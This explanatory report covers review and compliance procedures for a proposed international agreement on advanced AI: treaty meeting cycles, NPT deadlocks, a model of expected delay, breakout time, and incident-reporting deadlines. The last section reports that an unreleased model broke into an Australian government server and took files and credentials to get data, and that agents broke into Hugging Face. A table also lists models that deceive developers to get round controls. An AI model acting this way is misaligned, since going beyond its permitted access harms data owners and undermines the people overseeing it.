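# Review and compliance procedures for an international agreement on advanced AI: meeting cycles and interim remedies

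## What compliance machinery does, and what exists for AI today

Compliance machinery is the set of bodies and procedures that states in an agreement use to find out whether each of them is keeping it, and to decide what to do when one is not. International law has no police force, and a state can usually decline to appear before an international court, so most serious agreements on weapons or pollution include their own machinery. An agreement on advanced AI would need it too, and the time pressure would be unusual, because treaty bodies usually meet once a year or less, while a training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, can finish in weeks or even days.

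As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), though researchers have published several drafts of one. Governments do have a human rights convention that has not entered into force, a scientific panel and a recurring dialogue at the United Nations, and two declarations from the autumn of 2026.

### The bodies, and one suspected breach

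A *party* is a state that has accepted an agreement as binding. The *conference of the parties* is the regular meeting of all of them and usually the highest decision-making body. A *review conference* is a less frequent meeting of the parties, commonly held every three to five years, to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purpose. Because a meeting of all parties is slow to convene and reach agreement, many agreements also have an *executive council*, a smaller group of parties that can take decisions *between sessions*, meaning between one full meeting and the next. The *secretariat* is the permanent staff, who collect reports, prepare meetings and, in some agreements, run inspections. A *compliance committee* examines possible breaches and recommends a response or, under some agreements, decides on one. Many agreements have only a conference and a secretariat.

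To see how the parts work together, suppose a treaty requires the secretariat's approval for any training run that uses more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute). On 1 March a company in Party A starts an unapproved run on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 8 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform about 7 × 10^24 operations a day, so the run crosses the limit after about two weeks. It ends on 27 March, having used 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

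Party B notices the site's power consumption on 10 March and writes to the secretariat, which asks Party A for an explanation. On 30 March Party A answers that the data centre was serving customers of an existing model. The secretariat's staff doubt this, send inspectors in April, and report in May that the chips worked as a single cluster and performed 1.8 × 10^26 operations of training. When the compliance committee takes up the report in June, Party A no longer disputes the figure but argues that the company trained two models, at 0.9 × 10^26 operations each, and so never crossed the limit. The committee learns that the company merged the two models afterwards, concludes that the training was a single run, and recommends that Party A put the merged model under seal. The executive council adopts the recommendation in September, and Party A ignores it. In November the conference of the parties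 makes a *non-compliance finding*, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations, and suspends Party A's vote. Two years later a review conference rewrites the definition of a training run so that nobody can split one in this way.

The work up to the May report is *verification*, the gathering and checking of evidence. The committee, the council and the conference then carry out the compliance procedure, which settles what follows from the evidence. The two need different people and can fail separately. Inspectors can count operations, but they have no authority to rule on whether two merged models are one run. A committee without inspectors can only weigh Party A's word against Party B's. The same operation count can also warrant different responses. Technical help might be sensible if Party A's regulator lacked the staff to notice the run, but suspension or worse might be sensible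 if the government ordered it.

Review of the whole agreement is also a separate process. In the example, the review conference considers whether 10^26 is still a sensible limit, and need not consider whether Party A broke it. For AI, the answer will soon change, because developers keep learning to get the same ability out of less computation. A fixed limit therefore permits more capable systems over time, even if every party obeys it. An accused party has an interest in confusing the two questions by arguing that the limit is out of date. That may be a good reason to amend the treaty, but it is no defence to a charge of breaking the limit while it was in force.

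### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is not yet in force, though the Council of Europe (2026) described it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind when Albania signed in June 2026. Under Article 30, five signatories must first ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, deposited by the European Union on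 15 May 2026.

The convention needs four more ratifications. Under Article 30, it would then enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If the last of the four arrived on 5 December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027. The conference of the parties would then have twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure, which also govern the format of national reports. Each party must submit its first report within two years of joining, so the earliest parties could wait until spring 2029. After that, parties must report "periodically", but the convention does not set the interval.

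Article 23 sets no fixed interval for meetings. The organisation's Secretary General calls the conference together "whenever necessary", and must do so if more than half of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, asks for it. On paper this is more flexible than an annual calendar, since an emergency session would not have to wait for a scheduled date. But one party cannot force a meeting by itself, and no clause guarantees that the conference will meet in any given year.

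Once it meets, the conference can exchange information, recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes. The convention sets up no executive council, compliance committee or international inspectorate. Article 26 leaves oversight to domestic bodies that each party designates, which must be independent and have adequate powers and resources. In the invented case, Party B could negotiate with Party A, or raise the matter at the conference and hope for a recommendation.

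It would probably also find that the convention did not cover the run. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. Each party chooses its own approach to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. Article 25 does require parties to share information about significant risks, including those that arise in research, even for unreleased systems. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI, rather than on training. The drafters were mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance and democratic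 institutions, for which a report every few years may be adequate.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has separate bodies for AI science and AI diplomacy. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assess research on the technology, and governments discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). Shortly before the Geneva meetings, the panel warned that the evidence governments need for AI policy might reach them too late for them to act. In September, before the next Dialogue, it released a thematic brief on AI safety and the loss of human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

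An AI agreement would benefit from a panel that can publish between sessions, but such a panel establishes facts about AI in general and does not investigate whether a particular state or company has kept a promise. The Dialogue has no commitments to enforce. At the Geneva events, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, said that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE said there that a treaty before the 2027 Dialogue would be "difficult".

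Technical standards are moving faster. According to Stokel-Walker, the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models in March 2025, and its backers are now turning it into a testing system. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that effort. States cannot enforce a limit on a model's capabilities until they agree on how to measure them, and whoever writes the tests will have a good deal of influence over who passes.

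### The September call and the Paris call

A 2026 proposal for convening states depends on measuring AI capabilities. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters. As published on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, and of the president of the European Commission. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

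The last clause would tie meetings to events instead of the calendar. If a model turned out to be able to, say, run a complex cyberattack unaided, the states would meet whether or not a session was due. This seems sensible for a technology that changes within months, but it would require an agreed threshold, a test for it, a developer or government with a duty to report the result, and an official with the power to call the meeting. The Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the call creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and has no binding force. Even if states assembled within a week of a threshold being crossed, they could still have no rule for what to do next or whose votes would decide it. A capability test also comes after at least some of the training, so a meeting triggered by the result would be too late to prevent that training.

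*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison is more ambitious than the text he signed, which only asks states to explore the idea. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day after the launch and listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing.

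Seven weeks later France produced its own text, the Paris call for AI safety and security, at a meeting of governments, companies and researchers that President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. According to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office announced that the signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. Global News also named Japan as an endorser, but Japan is not on that list. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

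ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers commit to disclosing known risks, admitting qualified outside evaluators and setting up ways to interrupt their systems. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a common repository, strengthen early warning of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

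The Paris call adds commitments from companies. Only states and organisations like the EU normally become parties to a treaty, yet AI developers hold nearly all the information that a verification body would need. Several developers have now promised to share some of it directly. The promise is voluntary, and the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor sanctions, as Libnanews observed in *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He may be too pessimistic about the repository, since standardised results would let outsiders compare one developer's models with another's even if nobody enforced anything. His objection is stronger on breaches, because the reported commitments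 include no body that would examine the case if a signatory broke its word.

### Governments and the idea of an international body

The main obstacle to a stronger body is opposition from the United States, home to most of the leading developers. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). At the Security Council his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, reports that Trump then unveiled a voluntary accord in which companies pledged internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. He called the pledges "morally binding".

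The United States has accepted some cooperation. It agreed with China on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and its Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting. It objects to a central authority, so there is some room for bilateral arrangements and exchanges of information, but much less for an executive council that could order an American company to stop a training run.

Some American developers want more international cooperation on AI than their government does. At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, as AP reported in *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). In July, staff from several AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could let the world "pace" AI development,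 according to Fortune (2026).

Governments that want an international arrangement mostly favour different ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has backed the Nordic proposal. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports closer exchanges on risk assessment but, Libnanews reported, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. China favours governance centred on the UN and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, but signed neither the September call nor the Paris call.

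The Indian Express column argues that middle powers should build a structure that the United States and China can join later, and warns that a regime without China would become a Western club and invite a rival bloc. The case for starting early is that procedures take years to negotiate and test, but inspectors from such a body could not enter the data centres where most frontier training happens, so the hardest parts of the machinery would go untested until the two countries joined. The column cites the UN's work on cyber security as its precedent. A group of governmental experts first met in 2004 and did not produce eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour until 2015. Its successor deadlocked in 2017, and the permanent mechanism that now continues the work is still non-binding.

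## How meeting cycles create delay

In the invented case of the split training run, the run took 26 days, and the conference made its finding about eight months after Party B first noticed the site's power consumption. The inspectors used some of that time. For much of the rest, the evidence was available, but the case had to wait for the next meetings of a committee, a council and finally the full conference. The process would have taken longer under many real treaties.

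### How often treaty bodies meet

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties, has one of the slowest meeting cycles. Its parties hold a four-week review conference every five years, and a preparatory committee meets for two weeks in each of the three years before it, according to a guide from VCDNP (2023), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna. The treaty has no executive council or permanent secretariat of its own. The IAEA's inspectors check nuclear material and its board considers suspected breaches, so the review conference mostly assesses the past five years and recommends action for the next five.

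The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, also has a review conference roughly every five years, and shorter meetings in most of the years between. It has a small support unit but no inspectorate, so the parties rely more on the meetings. In December 2001 the parties suspended their fifth review conference for eleven months, after the United States proposed on the last day to end the mandate of the group negotiating a verification protocol. The pandemic delayed the ninth conference from 2021 to late 2022, and the tenth is due by the end of 2027.

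Some other agreements have more frequent meetings. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention hold a full conference every year, as do the parties to the UN climate convention. The chemical convention also has a 41-member executive council that meets several times a year, and the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors usually meets five times. A council can act at those sessions only within the powers that the parties have given it.

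### Where the time goes

The first delay in handling a suspected breach is the wait for a session. On 22 May 2026, the last day of their most recent conference, the NPT parties fixed the dates of the next cycle. According to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a transcript of that morning's session, the first preparatory meeting will run from 10 to 21 July 2028 and the next review conference will be in 2031. The review process therefore has no meeting scheduled for more than two years. The Netherlands had proposed a shorter cycle with a conference in 2030, but the president found no consensus for it.

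Deadlines for documents can add to the delay. Under the draft rules that the UN climate conference follows, the secretariat sends out the agenda and supporting papers at least six weeks before the opening, and the climate convention requires six months' notice of a proposed amendment. These deadlines are reasonable because translators need time to work on the papers and ministries need time to decide their positions. But a matter that comes up five weeks before an annual conference may have to wait 13 months instead of one, unless the parties agree to add it late.

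Many treaty conferences decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others want by formally objecting. Links between subjects make this worse. NPT conferences divide their work among three main committees, which deal broadly with disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. As of 2023, according to VCDNP, none had adopted a substantive report since 2000. Even when delegations were close to agreement on peaceful uses, they were reluctant to commit while the other subjects were unresolved. Disputes over one subject can therefore delay an uncontroversial decision on another for years.

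If a session ends without a decision, the matter normally waits until the next session, which adds a full meeting cycle to the delay. Sessions can also be postponed, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The NPT conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

The last three NPT review conferences all ended without a substantive outcome. In 2015 the dispute was about the Middle East. According to the United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (2015), the 184-paragraph draft asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference by March 2016 on ridding the region of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada would not accept this, and Canada also complained that delegations had received the text at 2 a.m. According to a United Nations University analysis, the president circulated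 the final draft well past midnight, which left delegates very little time to consult their governments.

The next conference was due in spring 2020 but did not meet until August 2022. This time only Russia openly opposed the draft. It wanted changes to five of the draft's more than 140 paragraphs and did not quote them, but five paragraphs concerned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had seized. The United Nations' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference Ends without Adopting Substantive Outcome Document* reports the conference president's statement that he learned of the specific objections at midday on the final day, too late to deal with them. The parties did agree to set up a working group on improving the review process and to hold the next conference after four years instead of five, to recover some of the lost time.

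That repair had to go through the same review process. Iran's objection kept a chair's summary of the 2023 preparatory session out of the official record, and in 2024 a footnote proposed by Russia ruled out using the summary as a basis for future work, according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Prepare for NPT Review Conference*. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* reported that the third session, in 2025, produced neither recommendations nor a decision on strengthening the process.

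In 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated a first draft very early and then revised it repeatedly. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the final day, Elbahtimy (2026) writes that agreement seemed within reach until the very end. By then Viet had cut or softened passages on the Korean peninsula, Zaporizhzhia and the hosting of nuclear weapons by allies. One paragraph, which said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, was still in brackets. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and objected that an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites had disappeared. Viet did not put the draft forward, so neither government had to block it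 in public.

The United States then proposed adopting seven paragraphs on strengthening the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, China called it selective and Russia rejected it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference adopted neither these paragraphs nor the rest of the text.

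Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that in all three years the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Moving them elsewhere might help, but this diagnosis may be too simple. Elbahtimy thinks that other disagreements could also have blocked the 2026 draft, and that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to it. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *The False Binary*, mention a similar reading of 2015, in which settling the Middle East dispute might not have been enough. If these disputes are mainly an outlet for wider distrust, taking one off the agenda will probably just lead to another.

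The treaty's obligations still bind its parties despite the three failures, and the IAEA's mandate to inspect does not depend on a conference document. Hartwell and Spilman see no clear relationship between consensus documents and later progress, and point out that proposals from the failed 1990 conference informed an agreement that widened IAEA inspectors' access. Elbahtimy calls this sort of reassurance misguided, because a treaty's strength also depends on its parties' political investment.

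A limit on training compute goes out of date, unlike the NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. NPT review conferences last agreed on a substantive outcome in 2010, and their next opportunity is in 2031. If parties to an AI agreement could revise a compute limit only at conferences with that record, the limit would stay unchanged for at least 21 years.

### The expected wait

A simple model shows how these delays add up. Suppose a body meets every *T* months, a matter must reach the agenda *c* months before a session, and each session has an independent chance *p* of failing to decide. If the matter is equally likely to arise at any point in the cycle, the next agenda deadline is *T*/2 months away on average, and the session opens *c* months after that.

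If the session fails, the matter waits another *T* months and faces the same odds again. Let *F* be the expected number of failures before a decision. With probability *p* there is one failure and the situation starts afresh, so *F* = *p*(1 + *F*), which gives *F* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each failure costs *T* months. The expected wait is therefore

*T*/2 + *c* + *Tp*/(1 − *p*).

For an annual conference with a six-week deadline and a 30 per cent chance of failure, *T* = 12, *c* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.3. The terms are then 6, 1.5 and about 5.1 months, for a total of about 12.6 months. The table compares this delay with the delays under other calendars, keeping the six-week deadline.

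| Body | Chance of failure | Wait for first eligible session (months) | Added by failed sessions (months) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council meeting every 3 months | 30% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 months |
| Annual conference | 30% | 7.5 | 5.1 | 12.6 months |
| Five-yearly conference | 30% | 31.5 | 25.7 | 4.8 years |
| Five-yearly conference | 64% | 31.5 | 105 | 11.4 years |

The 64 per cent in the last row comes from the NPT's record. Hartwell and Spilman count consensus final documents only in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, so seven of the eleven conferences, including the one in 2026, ended without one. The 1995 conference is debatable because the parties agreed no final declaration but extended the treaty indefinitely. Counting it as a success reduces the expected wait to 8.6 years.

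The formula also gives some idea of which reform would save more time. At a failure rate of one third, ending deadlock saves exactly as much time as meeting twice as often. Above one third, changing the voting rule to end deadlock saves more. The NPT's failure rate is well above one third.

The model understates the delay because it assumes that breaches begin at random times. A government planning a breach can check the meeting calendar and begin just after the agenda deadline. The first term is then *T* instead of *T*/2, and the total delay with an annual conference is 18.6 months.

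Failures are also not independent of one another. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Panda attributes the conference's run of failures mainly to growing discord among the nuclear-weapon states, chiefly Russia, the United States and China. Such discord persists between sessions. Suppose that half of all matters arise in good times, with a 10 per cent chance of failure at each session, and half in bad times, with a 50 per cent chance. The average failure rate is still 30 per cent, but the expected wait rises from 12.6 to 14.2 months because matters that arise in bad times are more likely to fail at several sessions in a row.

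The formula also omits postponed sessions, the time inspectors need before a meeting, and the time governments need after it. But an emergency session or a decision by correspondence could shorten the wait considerably, if the treaty allows one.

### Whether a response comes in time

Whether 12.6 months is too long depends on what a violator can do in the meantime. A response is timely if

detection time + decision time + time to act < breakout time,

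where breakout time runs from the start of the breach to a result that nobody can undo. The waiting formula covers only the second term.

This approach comes from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's standard agreement, from the early 1970s, aims at the "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity of material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium). To define "timely", the agency estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components, and set detection goals of about the same order. These *timeliness goals* are one month for plutonium separated from spent fuel and for highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium still in spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched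 uranium.

By the IAEA's own estimate, a state that already has plutonium metal needs only seven to ten days to turn it into bomb components, so inspectors could detect a diversion within the agency's one-month goal and still be too late. The agency's detection goals also don't account for the time governments need to decide on a response and carry it out. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 came closer to doing so. It made "timely warning" a consideration in approving the reprocessing of spent fuel, meaning that the United States should learn of a diversion well before the other state could make a bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran likewise sought a breakout time of at least a year, so that other governments would have time to respond.

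Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had raised the political side of the problem in *After Detection—What?*, a 1961 essay in Foreign Affairs. Negotiators were then preoccupied with how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that detection deters a government only if it expects to lose more from the response than it gains from the breach, and he doubted that detection alone would bring a sufficient response. The evidence may be ambiguous. Leaders who staked their reputation on a treaty may not want to admit that it has failed, and their voters may not want to pay for rearmament. He cited the 1930s, when the British government knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles but was slow to react.

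Iklé's argument implies that frequent meetings never guarantee a fast response, even where they are necessary. A council that meets every week still misses the deadline if its members would rather not decide, and the formula represents this as a failure rate close to one.

In the invented case, breakout took 26 days if completing the model counts as the point of no return. Party B noticed the run on the ninth day, which left 17 days to decide and act. On average, an annual conference would miss that deadline by about a year, and the quarterly council in the table would miss it by nearly four months. Real prohibited runs might be shorter or longer, depending on the limit and the hardware.

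### The pace of AI

If a violator has to build a data centre before the training run, and others can see the construction, the building work counts towards breakout time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre at 12 months and the fastest frontier build so far at about four. Adding a 26-day training run brings breakout time to almost 13 months in the first case and almost five in the second.

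An annual conference, at 12.6 months, would leave about a week for both detection and action in the first case and would be far too late in the second. The quarterly council would have ample time in the first case and about two and a half weeks in the second. These estimates assume that there is construction to see. A violator can skip the building stage if the chips already sit in a data centre that serves customers, as they did in the invented case. What an agreement monitors therefore matters as much as how often its bodies meet, because inspectors who track chip deliveries and building sites give the council months more time than inspectors who track only training runs.

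Finke uses the four-month figure for a different purpose, to recommend a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. This would give members time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement starts building a site large enough for a run at the limit. The notice period seems sensible on its own, but if the conference met only once a year, an accused party could often leave before its case had been considered. The party would still be answerable for what it did as a member, although the agreement would no longer cover its next run.

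Computing capacity also grows while a matter waits. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues, quarterly sales will grow about 2.6-fold during a 12.6-month wait, sixteenfold over the three years that one draft AI agreement leaves between reviews, and about a hundredfold over a five-year cycle like the NPT's. The trend could well slow before then. But even if each doubling took twice as long, quarterly sales would grow tenfold in five years, and inspectors would have far more hardware to track than the negotiators had planned for.

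### The case for slow cycles

The first advantage of a slow calendar is time to prepare. Delegates who receive a text at 2 a.m. cannot consult their governments, and a diplomat who has to decide in a hurry is safer rejecting the text than accepting it. The 2026 conference failed, but Elbahtimy credits the early first draft with bringing the parties much closer to agreement than many had expected. More frequent sessions with less preparation could easily fail more often, which would cancel some of the time saved.

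Making decisions that states regard as legitimate also takes time. Hartwell and Spilman criticise the pursuit of consensus but accept that a robust consensus document carries the highest formal legitimacy of any NPT outcome. Conference presidents have tried to speed up negotiations by inviting 15 to 25 influential states to negotiate in a small group, but VCDNP notes that excluded states have criticised the lack of transparency. In 2015 Singapore complained that the final text left out paragraphs the delegations had negotiated and agreed. An AI agreement would need many governments to enforce its rules on companies at home, and a government has less reason to carry out a decision it had no part in.

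Meetings are also expensive, and the expense falls hardest on small states. Only about 130 of the 191 NPT parties took part in the 2026 conference, even though it normally meets just once every five years. In the final week, several strands of negotiation run at once, and a delegation of two cannot follow them all. Monthly meetings on AI would favour governments with permanent missions and technical staff, and these are often the governments whose companies build the models.

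These are good reasons to take time over changes to the rules, which bind every party for years, but much weaker reasons to take a year over a suspected breach. A small body can decide whether a training cluster should stay switched off until inspectors arrive, and the full conference can overturn the order later if it was a mistake.

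## Reports and incident notices between meetings

A council can act at short notice only if it knows that something has happened. In the invented case, that depended on Party B noticing how much power a data centre was drawing. Most agreements require parties to report on themselves, which reduces the reliance on luck. A *baseline declaration* records what a party has when it joins. *Periodic reports* update the record, usually once a year. In an *event-triggered notice*, a party informs others of a specific event within hours or days.

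### Baselines and annual reports

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, relies on the first two. Under Article 7, a new party has three months to give the secretariat figures for its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals in a base year, which was 1986 for the original group of CFCs. If it has no actual data, it may submit its best estimates. After that, it sends annual figures within nine months of the end of each year, so data for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026.

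The secretariat uses these figures to calculate consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. The limit is usually a percentage of the baseline, which gives governments a motive to overstate the baseline. A party that wants to revise its baseline later has to justify the change with documents. An AI agreement could create the same motive if it capped computing capacity at a share of what each party declared. It could also give governments a motive to declare too little if it put declared chips under monitoring, as a chip register in one draft agreement would.

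When a report is late, the secretariat sends reminders and gives the party's name to a ten-member Implementation Committee. The annual meeting of the parties then adopts a decision that lists the parties that have not reported and records them as in non-compliance with their reporting duty until the data arrive. The penalty is mostly embarrassment, but developing countries also get money for the national offices that collect the figures, which is sensible where reports are late because those offices lack staff.

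False reports are harder to deal with, because the protocol has no inspectors. The secretariat can compare one party's reported exports with another's imports, but this misses a factory that sells its output at home without telling the government. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Later measurements traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Scientists detected the discrepancy because CFC-11 accumulates in the atmosphere, where anyone can sample it. AI training leaves no such trace, so an AI agreement would need other figures to check declarations against, such as chip makers' sales and data centres' power use.

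The information in annual reports is also old by the time it arrives. If reports are due nine months after the year ends, the events they describe took place between nine and 21 months earlier. A 26-day training run in January 2025, for example, would appear in a report due in September 2026. Annual reports can show inspectors how a country's stock of chips is growing, but they arrive far too late to warn anyone about a training run.

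### Notices triggered by an event

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Under the convention, the party where an accident happens must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, if the accident may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, and promptly follow up with what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. Each party must have a contact point available at all hours.

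The convention sets no deadline in hours and no numerical threshold, so a government that reports late can argue that it did not yet know how serious the accident was. No body verifies the notice, and there is no penalty for a false one. Another party can, however, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice unless one of them has opted out. In practice, other countries rely on their own radiation monitors as a check.

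The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, are more exact. When a national authority learns of an unusual outbreak, it assesses whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of other countries restricting travel or trade. If any two of these four criteria are met, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Governments must report smallpox and a few other diseases even if the criteria are not met.

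The 24 hours start at the assessment, not at the first case. Under the regulations, national authorities should also assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so even a diligent government may take three days to give notice after a report reaches the capital, and reports can take weeks to get there.

WHO can act on reports from the press, scientists or other states without waiting for the government concerned to come forward. It can ask that government for verification, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's offer of help, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and they asked for information the next day. Chinese officials answered on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit, but the regulations provide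 no penalty for a late reply.

### Deadlines for AI companies

The European Union and California both set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, specifies deadlines in days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

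| Event | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a public safety or police authority |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury or the harm is catastrophic |
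| Death of a person | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, stolen weights or a catastrophic risk |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic or a loss of control injures someone |
| Model deceives its developer to get round controls | No separate category | 15 days, if this materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Follow-up | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | No fixed schedule |

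California's law defines "catastrophic" as, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU code therefore covers many more events, and its follow-up schedule makes it easier to send an incomplete first report. California's law better covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer but may not have hurt anybody yet. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

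California can fine these developers up to $1 million per violation, including for missing a deadline or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In the EU, the duty to report applies whether or not a company has signed the code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model if it doubts a report.

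Both deadlines run from the day the company finds out. Suppose Party A in the invented case had such rules for unapproved training runs, and the company noticed on 15 March that its run had crossed the limit by mistake that day. Under a five-day deadline, the regulator would have known by 20 March, a week before the run ended, but a 15-day deadline would have let the company wait until 30 March, three days after the run ended. A company that broke the limit on purpose would presumably not have reported it at all.

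### Two late notices in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model was looking up how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it had difficulty getting the figures from the public Medicare statistics service, it found a way to run commands on the server and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company discovered the breach in mid-August, while looking for other victims after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It told the government on 10 September.

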